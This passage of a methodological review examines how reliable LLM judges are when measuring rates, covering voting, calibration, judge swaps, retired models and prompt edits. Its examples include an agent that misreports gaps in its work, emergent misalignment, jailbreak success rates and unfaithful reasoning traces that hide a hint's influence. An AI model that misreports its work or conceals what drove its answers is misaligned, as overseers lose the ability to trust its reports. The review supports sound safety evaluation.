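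The new model is much better calibrated but not very informative. On the balanced split, its 95% intervals contained the true rate in 19 of 21 settings. Its intervals for the false-alarm rate did equally well but were 53 percentage points wide on average. In simulations with a true rate of 30%, ten ratings and $\rho = 0.75$, the model overestimated the rate by 5.3 points, compared with 7.5 for a single uncorrected run. Most judges in the table above have correlations near 0.75 or higher.

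The results also depend on Youden's J, the rate at which the judge flags truly positive items minus the rate at which it flags truly negative ones. The estimated true rate was off by 2.7 points on average where J was above 0.8, and by 33.5 points where J was below 0.2. Zhang and Martinez recommend estimating J from a small labelled sample before trusting the model. They recommend prediction-powered inference or a similar method, which needs fewer assumptions, if a random sample of labels is available and only the overall rate matters.

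They also tested a version that uses both kinds of data. With labels for 10% of items, the average error in the estimated true rate fell from 12.2 to 2.7 points in settings where J was positive. This drop overstates the benefit, because they selected the labelled items to contain nearly the same share of positives as the full set, and that share is what the model has to estimate.

### What a majority vote changes

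In the laboratory example, a majority vote over 11 runs removes most errors on transcripts where judge 1's verdict varies between runs. False alarms fall from 46 to 27 and misses from 13 to 10. Almost all the remaining errors are on transcripts where judge 1 gives the same wrong verdict every time. If the judge is wrong on an output 70% of the time, a majority vote over 11 runs raises that to about 92%.

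Voting can also shift the observed rate. Averaging all the verdicts would leave it at 12.0%, but the majority vote lowers it to 10.4% by discarding sporadic false alarms. A judge with voting is in effect a new judge configuration, with a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.97. If the laboratory corrected the 10.4% with the error rates of a single run, it would get about 6.7%, two points below the true rate.

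Whether a voting rule helps depends on which of the judge's errors vary from run to run. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested a rule that passes a proof only if three runs by the same judge all pass it. The rule raised the agreement score from 0.851 to 0.888 for GPT-OSS and from 0.810 to 0.849 for Gemma, both of which tended to pass too many proofs. It did not beat the best single run for DeepSeek, which did not have this tendency.

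*Reliability without Validity* found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to be repeatable but biased. In three to five runs per judge on MT-Bench at temperature 0, Qwen had the highest agreement with itself, with an alpha of 0.992. But when the researchers showed it every pair of answers in both orders, the first answer's share of wins was 19 points away from the 50% that an unbiased judge would give. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable, at 0.958, but its bias was only 0.4 points. The most repeatable of these judges, Qwen, was also one of the least accurate. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, its kappa was 0.289, compared with 0.875 for Opus.

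### Reliability coefficients also depend on the test set

Psychologists have long used reliability coefficients to check tests, and some researchers now apply them to judges. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that several of these coefficients don't isolate the judge. One is KR-20, which measures how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it. For a judge that checks each answer against $K$ criteria,

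$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. If all the answers are of similar quality, $s^2$ is small and the coefficient is low, however accurate the judge is.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 constructed answers to science questions against ten criteria each, and could parse the verdicts for 180 of them. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A KR-20 of 0.52 is therefore not evidence of an unreliable judge here, because a judge that made no errors would have had almost the same value. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

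Two other coefficients, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, look like the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. When Zhu calculated them from the error-free verdicts, the dependability index was 0.54 to 0.68 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85, although the correct value was 1. Measuring the judge's actual error rates required correct labels, but it was more useful because it showed that the judge was too lenient. The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent criteria and rejected 0.1% of the present ones.

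Intraclass correlations can mislead in the same way. Yagubyan had the two judges score each answer from 1 to 10 and reports intraclass correlations of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. By convention, the first is poor to moderate and the second is moderate to good. But the average scores were 9.3 and 9.4, so there was little difference in quality for the judges to detect. With the same random variation, the correlations would have been higher on a set that also included bad answers. Zhu suggests calculating such coefficients on the correct labels as well, which shows how much of their value comes from the test set. Even a well-chosen coefficient from repeated runs measures only the noise under one prompt, and the verdicts may still change if someone rewords the instructions.

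### Repeats, new outputs or more labels

For an observed rate, new outputs are usually a better purchase than repeats. The relevant correlation here covers all items together, whatever their true label, and it follows from the flip rate $f$ and the observed rate $p$:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{f}{2p(1-p)}$$

For judge 1 this is $1 - 0.037/0.211 \approx 0.83$. The next table shows the standard error of the observed rate for different ways of using the judge.

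| Outputs | Runs per output | Verdicts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.32 |

New outputs also cost more, because somebody has to generate them. If producing an output costs $c$ times as much as one verdict, a standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of runs per output as

$$\sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

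At $c = 20$, judge 1 should run about twice on each transcript. Long agent tasks may cost much more than 20 times as much as a verdict, and then a few extra runs are sensible. On ordinary benchmarks, it is better to use more prompts and run the judge once on each output. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to resolve with its main judge. It traced this to the limited number of prompts, so a perfectly deterministic judge would have had the same problem.

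If the laboratory wants to correct judge 1's rate, adding labels would help more than repeat judging. With 100 positive and 200 negative labels, the Rogan–Gladen interval was ±4.3 points. Unlimited repeats on the 1,000 transcripts would narrow it to ±4.2, whereas another 200 negative labels would narrow it to ±3.6.

Repeats are more valuable when individual verdicts have consequences, such as when they decide which transcripts go to a safety review or serve as training data. A second run is also the only way to measure a configuration's noise, and without that measurement nobody can tell whether a small change in a rate after a prompt edit is real. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five runs for published leaderboards. For a single rate, one repeat on a few hundred outputs gives a usable estimate of the flip rate.

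Reviewers can also use disagreement between runs to choose which transcripts to check. In the laboratory example, the 115 transcripts on which the judge wavers account for about 23 of the 59 errors in a typical run, and five runs would disagree on about 77 of them. A reviewer who read only those 77 would miss the 36 errors that the judge makes in every run, so the human sample also has to include transcripts on which all the runs agree.

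## Replacing the judge model

If a judge makes the same error every time, repeat runs won't reveal it. Scoring the same outputs with a second judge can, as long as the second judge doesn't make the same error, but determining which judge is more accurate requires human labels.

### Emergent misalignment under three judges

Some models trained on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. They usually measure it with a judge that scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a blog post from June 2026, reports the misalignment rates that three judges gave for the same 400 responses from one such model.

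| Judge | Positive verdicts | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 39 of 396 | 9.85% |
| GPT-OSS | 23 of 400 | 5.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 400 | 0.50% |

The highest rate is almost 20 times the lowest. GPT-4o's total is four verdicts short, but counting all four as positive would raise its rate only to 10.75%. Some of the difference may come from the shared threshold, since a judge that gives higher scores overall will put fewer answers below 30.

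The paper that introduced this model reports a rate of about 21.5%, compared with 9.85% in the post. The paper scored its own responses with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whereas the post's author generated new responses and scored them with the November version. With 400 responses, sampling alone would typically move the rate by about 2 points, so something else must have contributed to the difference. It could have been the judge, the generation settings or both. Scoring the new responses with the August version would separate the two effects, but the author could no longer access that version on Azure, the Microsoft cloud service the earlier researchers had used.

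The author also labelled 100 of the responses by hand, deliberately including many on which the judges disagreed or whose scores were close to the threshold. The share of positives among these 100 therefore can't be used to estimate the share among all 400. For instance, if the sample included all 39 of GPT-4o's positives, they would make up 39% of it, compared with about 10% of the full set. The selection also distorts each judge's precision and sensitivity, and there was only one annotator. Still, GPT-4o's positives in the sample were mostly right, and it missed others that the author counted as misaligned. If the same is true of the remaining 300 responses, even the highest of the three rates is too low by the author's definition.

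Enriched samples can still be useful for comparing judges. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), four additional judges scored 1,000 responses, including all those in which the model restarted its answer. This selection inflated the absolute rates, but all the judges agreed on which model restarted most often.

Another way to avoid the problem is to compare rates only within one round of judging. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares each result with a control from the same round and never compares rates across rounds. It also uses a locally run Qwen2.5-72B as its judge, so no provider can withdraw it.

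### Jailbreak judges and human labels

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 responses from the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench, each labelled by three people. One judge was a classifier that HarmBench's creators trained for this task. The others were small general-purpose models given a short rubric. The published figures imply that the human majority labelled 270 responses, or 45.3%, as harmful. Dividing a judge's sensitivity by its precision gives the factor by which it would over- or understate that rate.

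| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Implied observed rate | Observed rate / true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% | 1.17 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% | 0.07 |

A paper could report a 53% or a 3% attack success rate for the same responses, depending on the judge model. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four judges, but it understates the rate by more than 80% because it misses most of the harmful responses.

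These ratios apply only when about 45% of responses are harmful. The counts imply that the classifier flags 16% of harmless responses and Phi-3.5-mini about 13%. If only 5% of responses were harmful, the classifier would flag about 20% of all responses and Phi-3.5-mini about 15%. With the same error rates, Phi-3.5-mini would then report three times the true rate instead of understating it by a fifth.

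Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision to remove false alarms. For the classifier this gives 44.1%, close to the true 45.3%, because the classifier misses few harmful responses. For Phi it lowers the estimate from 36.2% to 29.4%, further from the truth. As Gao notes, a precision correction cannot make up for low sensitivity. The precision must also be measured at the same true rate as the data being corrected. If 5% of responses were harmful, the classifier's precision would be about 24%, and multiplying by 0.835, its precision in this dataset, would give an estimate of 17%. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this problem.

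The results do not show that trained classifiers are better than prompted judges in general. The three prompted models have at most about 7 billion parameters and ran in compressed form, and Gao did not tune their instructions. The classifier also had an advantage, since HarmBench built this dataset to validate it. A stronger model with a better prompt might have much higher sensitivity, but readers cannot determine a judge's sensitivity from a paper that reports only an attack success rate.

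### Replacing the rules in a vulnerability scanner

Garak is an open-source scanner that sends attack prompts to a model and reports how many succeed in each category. Most of its built-in judges are rules, such as searches for refusal phrases. Erez and colleagues ran 25 attack categories against three models and had Grok-4.1 also judge the roughly 23,000 responses with a general rubric. Garak's default judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of responses, the study's threshold for concern, in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. The average disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

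A disagreement rate is not the same as a change in the observed rate, because disagreements can cancel. If $b$ of $N$ responses are positive only under the first judge and $c$ only under the second, then

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{b+c}{N}, \qquad \text{change in rate} = \frac{|b-c|}{N}$$

The disagreement is therefore an upper limit on the change. The study's main uncertainty figure of up to ±33 points applies only if all of Grok's disagreements with a reference model go in one direction, so the actual shifts may be smaller.

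The 97% disagreement is too high to be noise, since two judges labelling at random would disagree about half the time. In that category, the default rule matched the reference on 2% of responses, so reversing its verdicts would have raised agreement to 98%. The rule probably uses a different definition of success or has its labels reversed.

Across the 22 unstable categories, Erez and colleagues report an accuracy of 72% for the default judges and 89% for Grok. Both figures use another LLM, GPT-5.2, as the reference, so any mistake that Grok and GPT-5.2 share counts as correct. To check GPT-5.2, the first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with it on 93% of them (kappa 0.85). GPT-5.2 had ten false positives and four false negatives, so its observed rate was 3 points above the human one.

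This check supports the overall ranking. Even if GPT-5.2 were wrong on 7% of all responses and every mistake favoured Grok, Grok's accuracy would still be 82%, compared with 79% for the default judges. But 200 responses spread over 25 categories leave only about eight per category, too few to confirm the result for any one category. The default rules also had higher measured accuracy than Grok in four of the 22 categories. In Leak Replay, for example, the default rules agreed with GPT-5.2 on 88% of responses, while Grok agreed with it on 79%.

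### Smaller differences between judges

Replacing the judge often changes a score by only a few points. In *VEILED-SH* (2026), a benchmark on indirect expressions of self-harm, three judges scored the same responses against detailed policies. The share of responses that fully met the policy differed between judges by 0.5 to 7.8 percentage points across 30 combinations of system and user profile.

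A shift of this size can still be larger than the judge's own noise. *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark on compiler code, measured both on the same 900 responses from nine models. When the original judge scored the responses again, each model's score stayed within 1.15 points of its earlier value. A different judge raised all nine scores, by 1.21 to 6.67 points.

Studies often defend their choice of judge by showing that another judge ranks the models in nearly the same order. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which tests AI tutors, three judges' rankings of 11 models correlated at 0.96 to 0.97. This is good evidence about the ranking, but a rank correlation does not detect a shift that affects all models, such as the one in *MLIRBench*.

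Two judges can also produce similar summary results while disagreeing on many individual responses. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) replaced a Llama judge with a Qwen judge to see whether the ranking of uncertainty measures would hold. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.906 or higher, but for one model the two judges agreed on only 72% of responses. On one task, each judge also excluded responses it considered abstentions or could not verify. The Llama judge excluded 233 of one model's 2,000 responses. When judges exclude different responses, their rates have different denominators, and part of the gap between the rates comes from the exclusions.

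Replacing the judge can also change the extraction rule. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), which tests AI doctors on simulated cases, two replacement judges ranked four models in the same order as the original judge. But the comparison with one of them, Qwen-Max, includes outputs that went through an extraction fallback, so it tests the whole scoring pipeline and not only the judge.

### Upgrading the judge

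A newer or larger judge is not always more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared Qwen3 models of increasing size, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's hosted model, from M2 to M2.7. Of 18 tests between neighbouring versions, only two showed a reliable improvement after correction for multiple testing, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. That step raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs. None of the nine tests between MiniMax releases showed a significant change, and the largest difference was 2.2 points.

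Two judges with equal accuracy can still produce different rates. If a new release raises ten more false alarms and misses ten fewer real cases than the old one, its accuracy stays the same but it counts 20 more positives. Anyone who replaces a judge therefore needs to compare the rates as well as the accuracy.

Parsing rules can make a new procedure look better than it is. Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B debated a much stronger model, accuracy rose by about 30 points between the first round and the final decision. But when the software couldn't parse a first-round reply, it recorded a vote for answer A, and when it couldn't parse a later reply, it kept the previous verdict. If it failed to parse many first-round replies, some of the gain came from replacing default votes with real ones. Nobody can check this, because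 the researchers saved neither the raw replies nor a record of the parsing failures.

#### Three ways a new version can differ

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Old and new versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals, and the scoring changed in a different way for each model.

| Upgrade | What changed | Suggested response |
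|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations | Convert scores between versions |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Weak proposals scored lower and strong ones higher, and many changed places | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score | Do not use the new judge |

The new Mistral version still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading only these would probably not notice that its scores had become almost useless. On code reviews, its scores still separated good work from bad. A judge that passes a test on one task therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

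Zhang and Yang propose a test to run before switching judge models, using about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples called *anchors*. It checks first whether the scores have bunched together, then whether their order has changed by more than it does between runs of one version, and finally whether the whole scale has moved. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the test correctly indicated that the scores needed converting, but it underestimated the shift, which was 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchors and 0.73 on the larger set of proposals. For Gemma, it overestimated the shift. These errors are a reason to include a random sample of real outputs among the anchors, alongside the hand-picked clear cases.

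Successive upgrades of the same judge model can shift scores in opposite directions. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 raised the average score by 45 points, and replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by 133. The second shift would have been hard to detect from the correlation with human scores, which was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6.

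#### A fixed judge can also become less accurate

A judge's error rates can change even when the judge stays the same, because the models it evaluates change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on responses from older, weaker models and tested them on responses from newer, stronger ones. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. On mathematics problems, all nine combinations of judge model and training method scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer responses.

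Some of this drop may be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. To isolate the effect of outdated training, Singh and colleagues trained new judges on the newer responses and tested both sets on the same pairs. The new judges were more accurate in every case, by up to 7.6 points. They also did nearly as well as the old judges on older responses, with differences between −3.3 and +2.1 points. A retrained judge can therefore replace the old one without much loss of accuracy on old outputs, although its rates may still differ.

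The study covers only specially trained judges that chose between two answers. A prompted general-purpose model may age differently, but its calibration labels can also go out of date as the evaluated models improve.

### When a hosted judge disappears

Providers decide how long their models remain available for use as judges. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun the GPT-4.1 judge from *Behind Aggregate Scores* or the GPT-4o mini judge from *MÖVE* through OpenAI's standard service. The shutdown also covers the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Until the shutdown, anyone with access to OpenAI's own service can use that version to score the 400 emergent-misalignment responses and make the missing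 comparison.

Some judge models become unavailable sooner than their users expect. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study, after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but not the English ones.

A judge can also change while its name stays the same. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge re-scored 150 answers after one day. It changed 24 of the 75 "endorse" labels and moved no answer into that category, whereas random flips would probably have gone both ways. The likely cause was an automatic update to the command-line program that sent the requests, after which the program added about 520 tokens to each request. The researchers then turned off automatic updates and made Claude, whose labels had stayed stable, their main judge.

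#### What breaks in a time series

Suppose the provider retires judge 1 after the laboratory has used it to track its agent for a year. The laboratory switches to judge 2, and the reported rate falls from 12% to 7% although the agent has not changed. The switch could also hide a real increase in misreporting. Judge 2 reports 12% only when the true rate reaches about 16%, so the true rate could nearly double without the reported rate rising above 12%.

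The laboratory also can no longer score new agents on the old scale, or measure judge 1's flip rate if it never did so. Its human labels remain valid, but judge 2 has to score the same transcripts before the laboratory can estimate judge 2's sensitivity and specificity.

#### Linking the two series

In an *overlap period*, both judges score the same outputs. On the laboratory's 1,000 transcripts, judge 1 gives 12% and judge 2 gives 7%, so switching judges changes the measured rate by about 5 points. If the judges' errors are unrelated, the 95% interval for this difference is about ±1.8 points. It would be ±2.6 points if each judge had scored its own batch of 1,000, because random differences between the batches would add noise.

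The simplest link adds 5 points to every later rate from judge 2, but this is exact only while the true rate stays the same. Writing $f$ for a judge's false-alarm rate and $J$ for Youden's J, the two observed rates are related by

$$p_{\text{old}} = f_{\text{old}} + \frac{J_{\text{old}}}{J_{\text{new}}}\,\big(p_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{new}}\big)$$

The next table compares two simple links with the rate that judge 1 would have given.

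| True rate | Judge 2 reports | Add 5 points | Multiply by 1.7 | Judge 1 would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 4.1% | 6.6% |
| 8.75% | 7.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 14.8% | 19.8% | 25.2% | 21.0% |

Both links are correct at the true rate where the laboratory measured the overlap. Further from that rate, adding a constant works better for these two judges, but that depends on their error rates. A single overlap batch gives only one point on the line, so the laboratory needs batches with clearly different rates, for example from several agents, to estimate the slope. It must also assume that each judge's error rates are the same across those batches.

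If the laboratory has kept its old transcripts, it can rescore the whole year with judge 2, which puts the entire series on one scale without a conversion formula. It can also compare the new verdicts with judge 1's stored ones, even after judge 1 is gone. But judge 1 will then be unavailable to score outputs from newer agents, on which the two judges may differ by a different amount. The best use of the notice period is therefore to run judge 1 on outputs from the latest agents.

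Linking converts judge 2's rates to judge 1's scale, so the converted rates keep judge 1's bias. Estimating the true rate requires calibrating each judge against human labels. Sunkavalli tested this kind of calibration on the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Without calibration, the change would have looked like a 133-point decline in the students' writing. Aligning each version separately with 100 human-scored essays reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average. A single calibration could still be off by about 13 points in either direction.

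#### Detecting a change nobody announced

Regularly re-scoring a fixed set of outputs can reveal a silent change to the judge model. In Sunkavalli's data, re-scoring 20 essays would usually have detected four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays. For yes-or-no verdicts on rare behaviours, the set should include plenty of positives, because 20 random transcripts from the laboratory would contain only one or two.

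*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) builds this check into continuous monitoring. The monitor mixes human-labelled anchors into the stream of new outputs and tracks the gap between the current judge's scores and the human labels. A worse product cannot affect the anchors, so a change in this gap indicates that the judge has changed. In simulated streams, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs with a model change and in 110 of 120 with a stricter scoring prompt. Repeating an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Each extra test is another chance for a false alarm, so a team that checks its judge continuously needs a method that allows for repeated testing.

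## Changing the judge's prompt, rubric, scale or threshold

A laboratory can keep the same judge model and still change the observed rate by editing the judge's instructions. If it rewords judge 1's question, asks for a score from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, or lets the model reason for longer, the property being measured stays the same. The true rate is still 8.75%, so any lasting change in the observed rate comes from a change in judge 1's error rates. But if a new rubric also counts agents that don't mention a gap in their work, the property itself changes. The true rate then rises, and a higher observed rate may be accurate.

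If an edit rewords the prompt but keeps the same criterion, the laboratory can keep its human labels and only has to run the new configuration on the same calibration set to estimate the new sensitivity and specificity. If the edit changes the criterion, the old labels were made under a different one, so people have to label the set again. One edit often does both. For example, a longer prompt with worked examples explains the task better but also settles borderline cases that the short prompt left open.

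### Wording, scale and reasoning effort

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) ran the broadest test of such edits. They had 10 recent models rate 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, and compared the scores with ratings from 10 to 15 people per sentence. They tested each model with four scales and three prompts, which ranged from a minimal instruction to a long one with detailed scoring rules, for a total of 120 designs per task.

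After conversion to a 1-to-7 scale, a judge's average score was typically 0.11 points away from the human average, and only 7% of designs were off by more than 0.3. Scores for single sentences were less accurate, with a typical error of 0.37 points for sentiment and more than 0.5 for most toxicity designs, but these errors largely cancelled out in the averages.

The main exception was a scale from −3 to 3, which made judges overrate toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Changing only the scale could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think judges read the zero as "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3, equivalent to 1 out of 7, but a judge that reads zero this way may give it a zero, equivalent to 4. Prompts that spelled out the meaning of each score reduced the problem. Toxicity judges' ratings differed by only 0.07 points on average between the other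 scales.

In a second task, the same 10 models graded 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Each judge saw the question, the answer and the verified correct answer, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. Combining the 10 models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 designs. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and the lowest was 92.7%. Reducing the reasoning effort had no detectable effect on accuracy.

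#### What a shift in leniency does to a rate

The prompts changed the kind of error judges made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define *leniency* as the share of a judge's errors that are false positives, here wrong answers marked correct. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the longest one, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 percentage points.

These shifts look alarming, but leniency is a share of the errors and not of all answers. If a judge is wrong on a share $e$ of the answers and its leniency is $L$, the observed rate differs from the true rate by

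$$p - \theta = eL - e(1-L) = e(2L-1)$$

The next table applies this to 600 answers at the average error rate of 3.5%. One error rate is reasonable for both prompts because prompt detail changed accuracy by only 0.4 points on average.

| Prompt | Errors | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Effect on the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 21 | 17 | 4 | +2.2 points |
| Longest | 21 | 11 | 10 | +0.2 points |

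A drop of 29 points in leniency therefore lowers the observed share of correct answers by about 2 points. At this error rate, raising leniency from 0% to 100% would increase that share by only 7 points. A 2-point shift can change which of two close models ranks first on a benchmark, but it rarely changes how a rate is interpreted.

#### How far the 96.5% can be trusted

Most of the reference labels in the grading task came from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the 60 designs gave an answer the same verdict, that verdict became the label. This rule labelled 553 of the 600 answers, and people labelled the other 47.

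The rule guarantees an average accuracy of at least about 90%, whatever the correct labels were. The designs were unanimous on 429 answers, so all of them count as right there, and on another 124 at least 90% of them count as right. A mistake that all the judges shared would not show up. Such mistakes were probably rare, because the judges had the verified answer and mostly just compared two answers. The sentence ratings, which have independent human labels, also support the view that most designs work well.

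This study is the strongest evidence against the claim that LLM judges are generally unreliable. For a well-defined task, especially one with a reference answer, ordinary changes to the prompt move the results only slightly. The effects grow when the cases are less clear. On the 47 answers that people had to settle, changing the prompt altered 17.5% of verdicts on average, and changing the model altered 36.5%. A safety study with mostly borderline outputs would resemble those 47 answers more than the full set.

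Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model is the largest source of variance. That holds for grading, where changing the model altered 4.1% of all verdicts, compared with 2.5% for the prompt and 2.0% for reasoning effort. For toxicity, the scale had a larger average effect than the model (0.19 against 0.15 points), mostly because of the scale from −3 to 3. No model was consistently the best judge. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with the human toxicity ratings in four of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, but came ninth in two others. A laboratory that chooses a judge by comparing models on one combination may therefore choose a model that ranks lower on others.

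### The layout of the judged text

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Judge Reliability Harness* that changing a response's layout harms a judge's accuracy more than paraphrasing it does. They added or removed blank lines, inserted extra spaces or indented lines, without changing the words. Four judges then scored the altered responses, and Dev and colleagues counted how often each score matched the expected one.

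Their own results make this doubtful. They also gave the judges unchanged copies of responses, which is the natural baseline. The table shows the average share of expected scores across the four judges. The layout column averages the results for the three kinds of layout change.

| Benchmark | Unchanged copies | Layout changed | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS (misuse) | 83% | 78% | 58% |
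| HarmBench (harmful content) | 68% | 56% | 72% |
| PERSUADE (student essays, scored 1 to 6) | 38% | 43% | 60% |

Layout changes lowered the score on two benchmarks and raised it on the third. On the essays, judges did 22 points better on paraphrases than on unchanged copies, although paraphrasing cannot make an essay that much easier to score. Each test used only about ten items, so differences of this size can easily arise by chance. The HarmBench result is a reason to run the test on a larger sample, because models format their answers differently and a judge that reacts to layout would favour some of them.

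### Two meanings of "faithful"

Changing the definition can have a much larger effect. Researchers call a model's written reasoning *faithful* if it acknowledges what influenced the answer. Young (2026) tested this in *Lie to Me* by giving 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a professor's suggestion. A second paper by Young, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored each of 10,276 reasoning traces in different ways. In all of these traces, a model had switched to the wrong answer that the hint favoured.

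One method was a pipeline that first searched each trace for 38 text patterns referring to a hint, such as "the professor suggested". If it found none, a panel of three LLMs decided by majority vote. In the other main method, a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The pipeline classified 82.6% of the traces as faithful, and the Sonnet judge classified 69.7% as faithful.

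| Type of hint | Traces | Pipeline | Sonnet judge | Faithful only for the pipeline | Faithful only for Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency with an earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| Grader hacking | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |
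| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 2,046 | 722 |

For sycophancy hints, the gap is over 43 points. In Young's example of a typical disagreement, a model writes that the professor suggested B, that it has carefully analysed the chemistry, and that it "also" arrives at B. The pipeline counts the trace as faithful because the hint is mentioned, but the Sonnet judge calls it unfaithful because the answer is presented as the result of independent analysis, with no acknowledgement that it depended on the hint.

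A safety team that wants to know whether reading traces would alert it to a hint should count mentions of the hint, while someone who wants to know whether the model gives its real reasons should count admissions of dependence on it. Neither count can establish that the hint caused the answer, because both are based only on the trace's text. Young gets evidence of causation by selecting traces in which the model switched to the hinted answer.

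The sycophancy counts fit this explanation well. Of the 1,097 traces that the Sonnet judge labelled faithful, the pipeline also labelled 1,095 faithful, as expected if one definition is a stricter version of the other. Cohen's kappa is only 0.06, but that is about the highest value possible given how often each method labels a trace faithful, so it does not show that the two methods are almost unrelated.

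But strictness cannot explain all the disagreements. If admitting dependence always required a mention that the pipeline could find, the last column of the table would contain only zeros. For metadata hints, the Sonnet judge is more lenient than the pipeline. It counted a remark that answer D fits "the expected format" as an indirect reference to the metadata, although no text pattern matched it. The two methods also use different models, which may account for part of the 12.9-point gap. Having Sonnet score the traces twice, once under each definition, would separate the effect of the model from that of the definition. Human labels would show how well each method applies its own definition, but the study has none.

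Many of the disagreements go in opposite directions, so they cancel out in the rates. For grader hacking, the methods disagree on 543 of the 2,829 traces (19%), but their rates differ by only 2.9 percentage points.

The choice of method also changes how the models rank on faithfulness. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of 12 under the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh under the Sonnet judge, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The two rankings correlate at 0.67, with a wide 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.90 because there are only 12 models. For DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline gives 94.8% and the Sonnet judge 74.8%, while an earlier study by other researchers reported 39%. That study also used a different prompt and model version, so the three figures do not show whether the model became more faithful.

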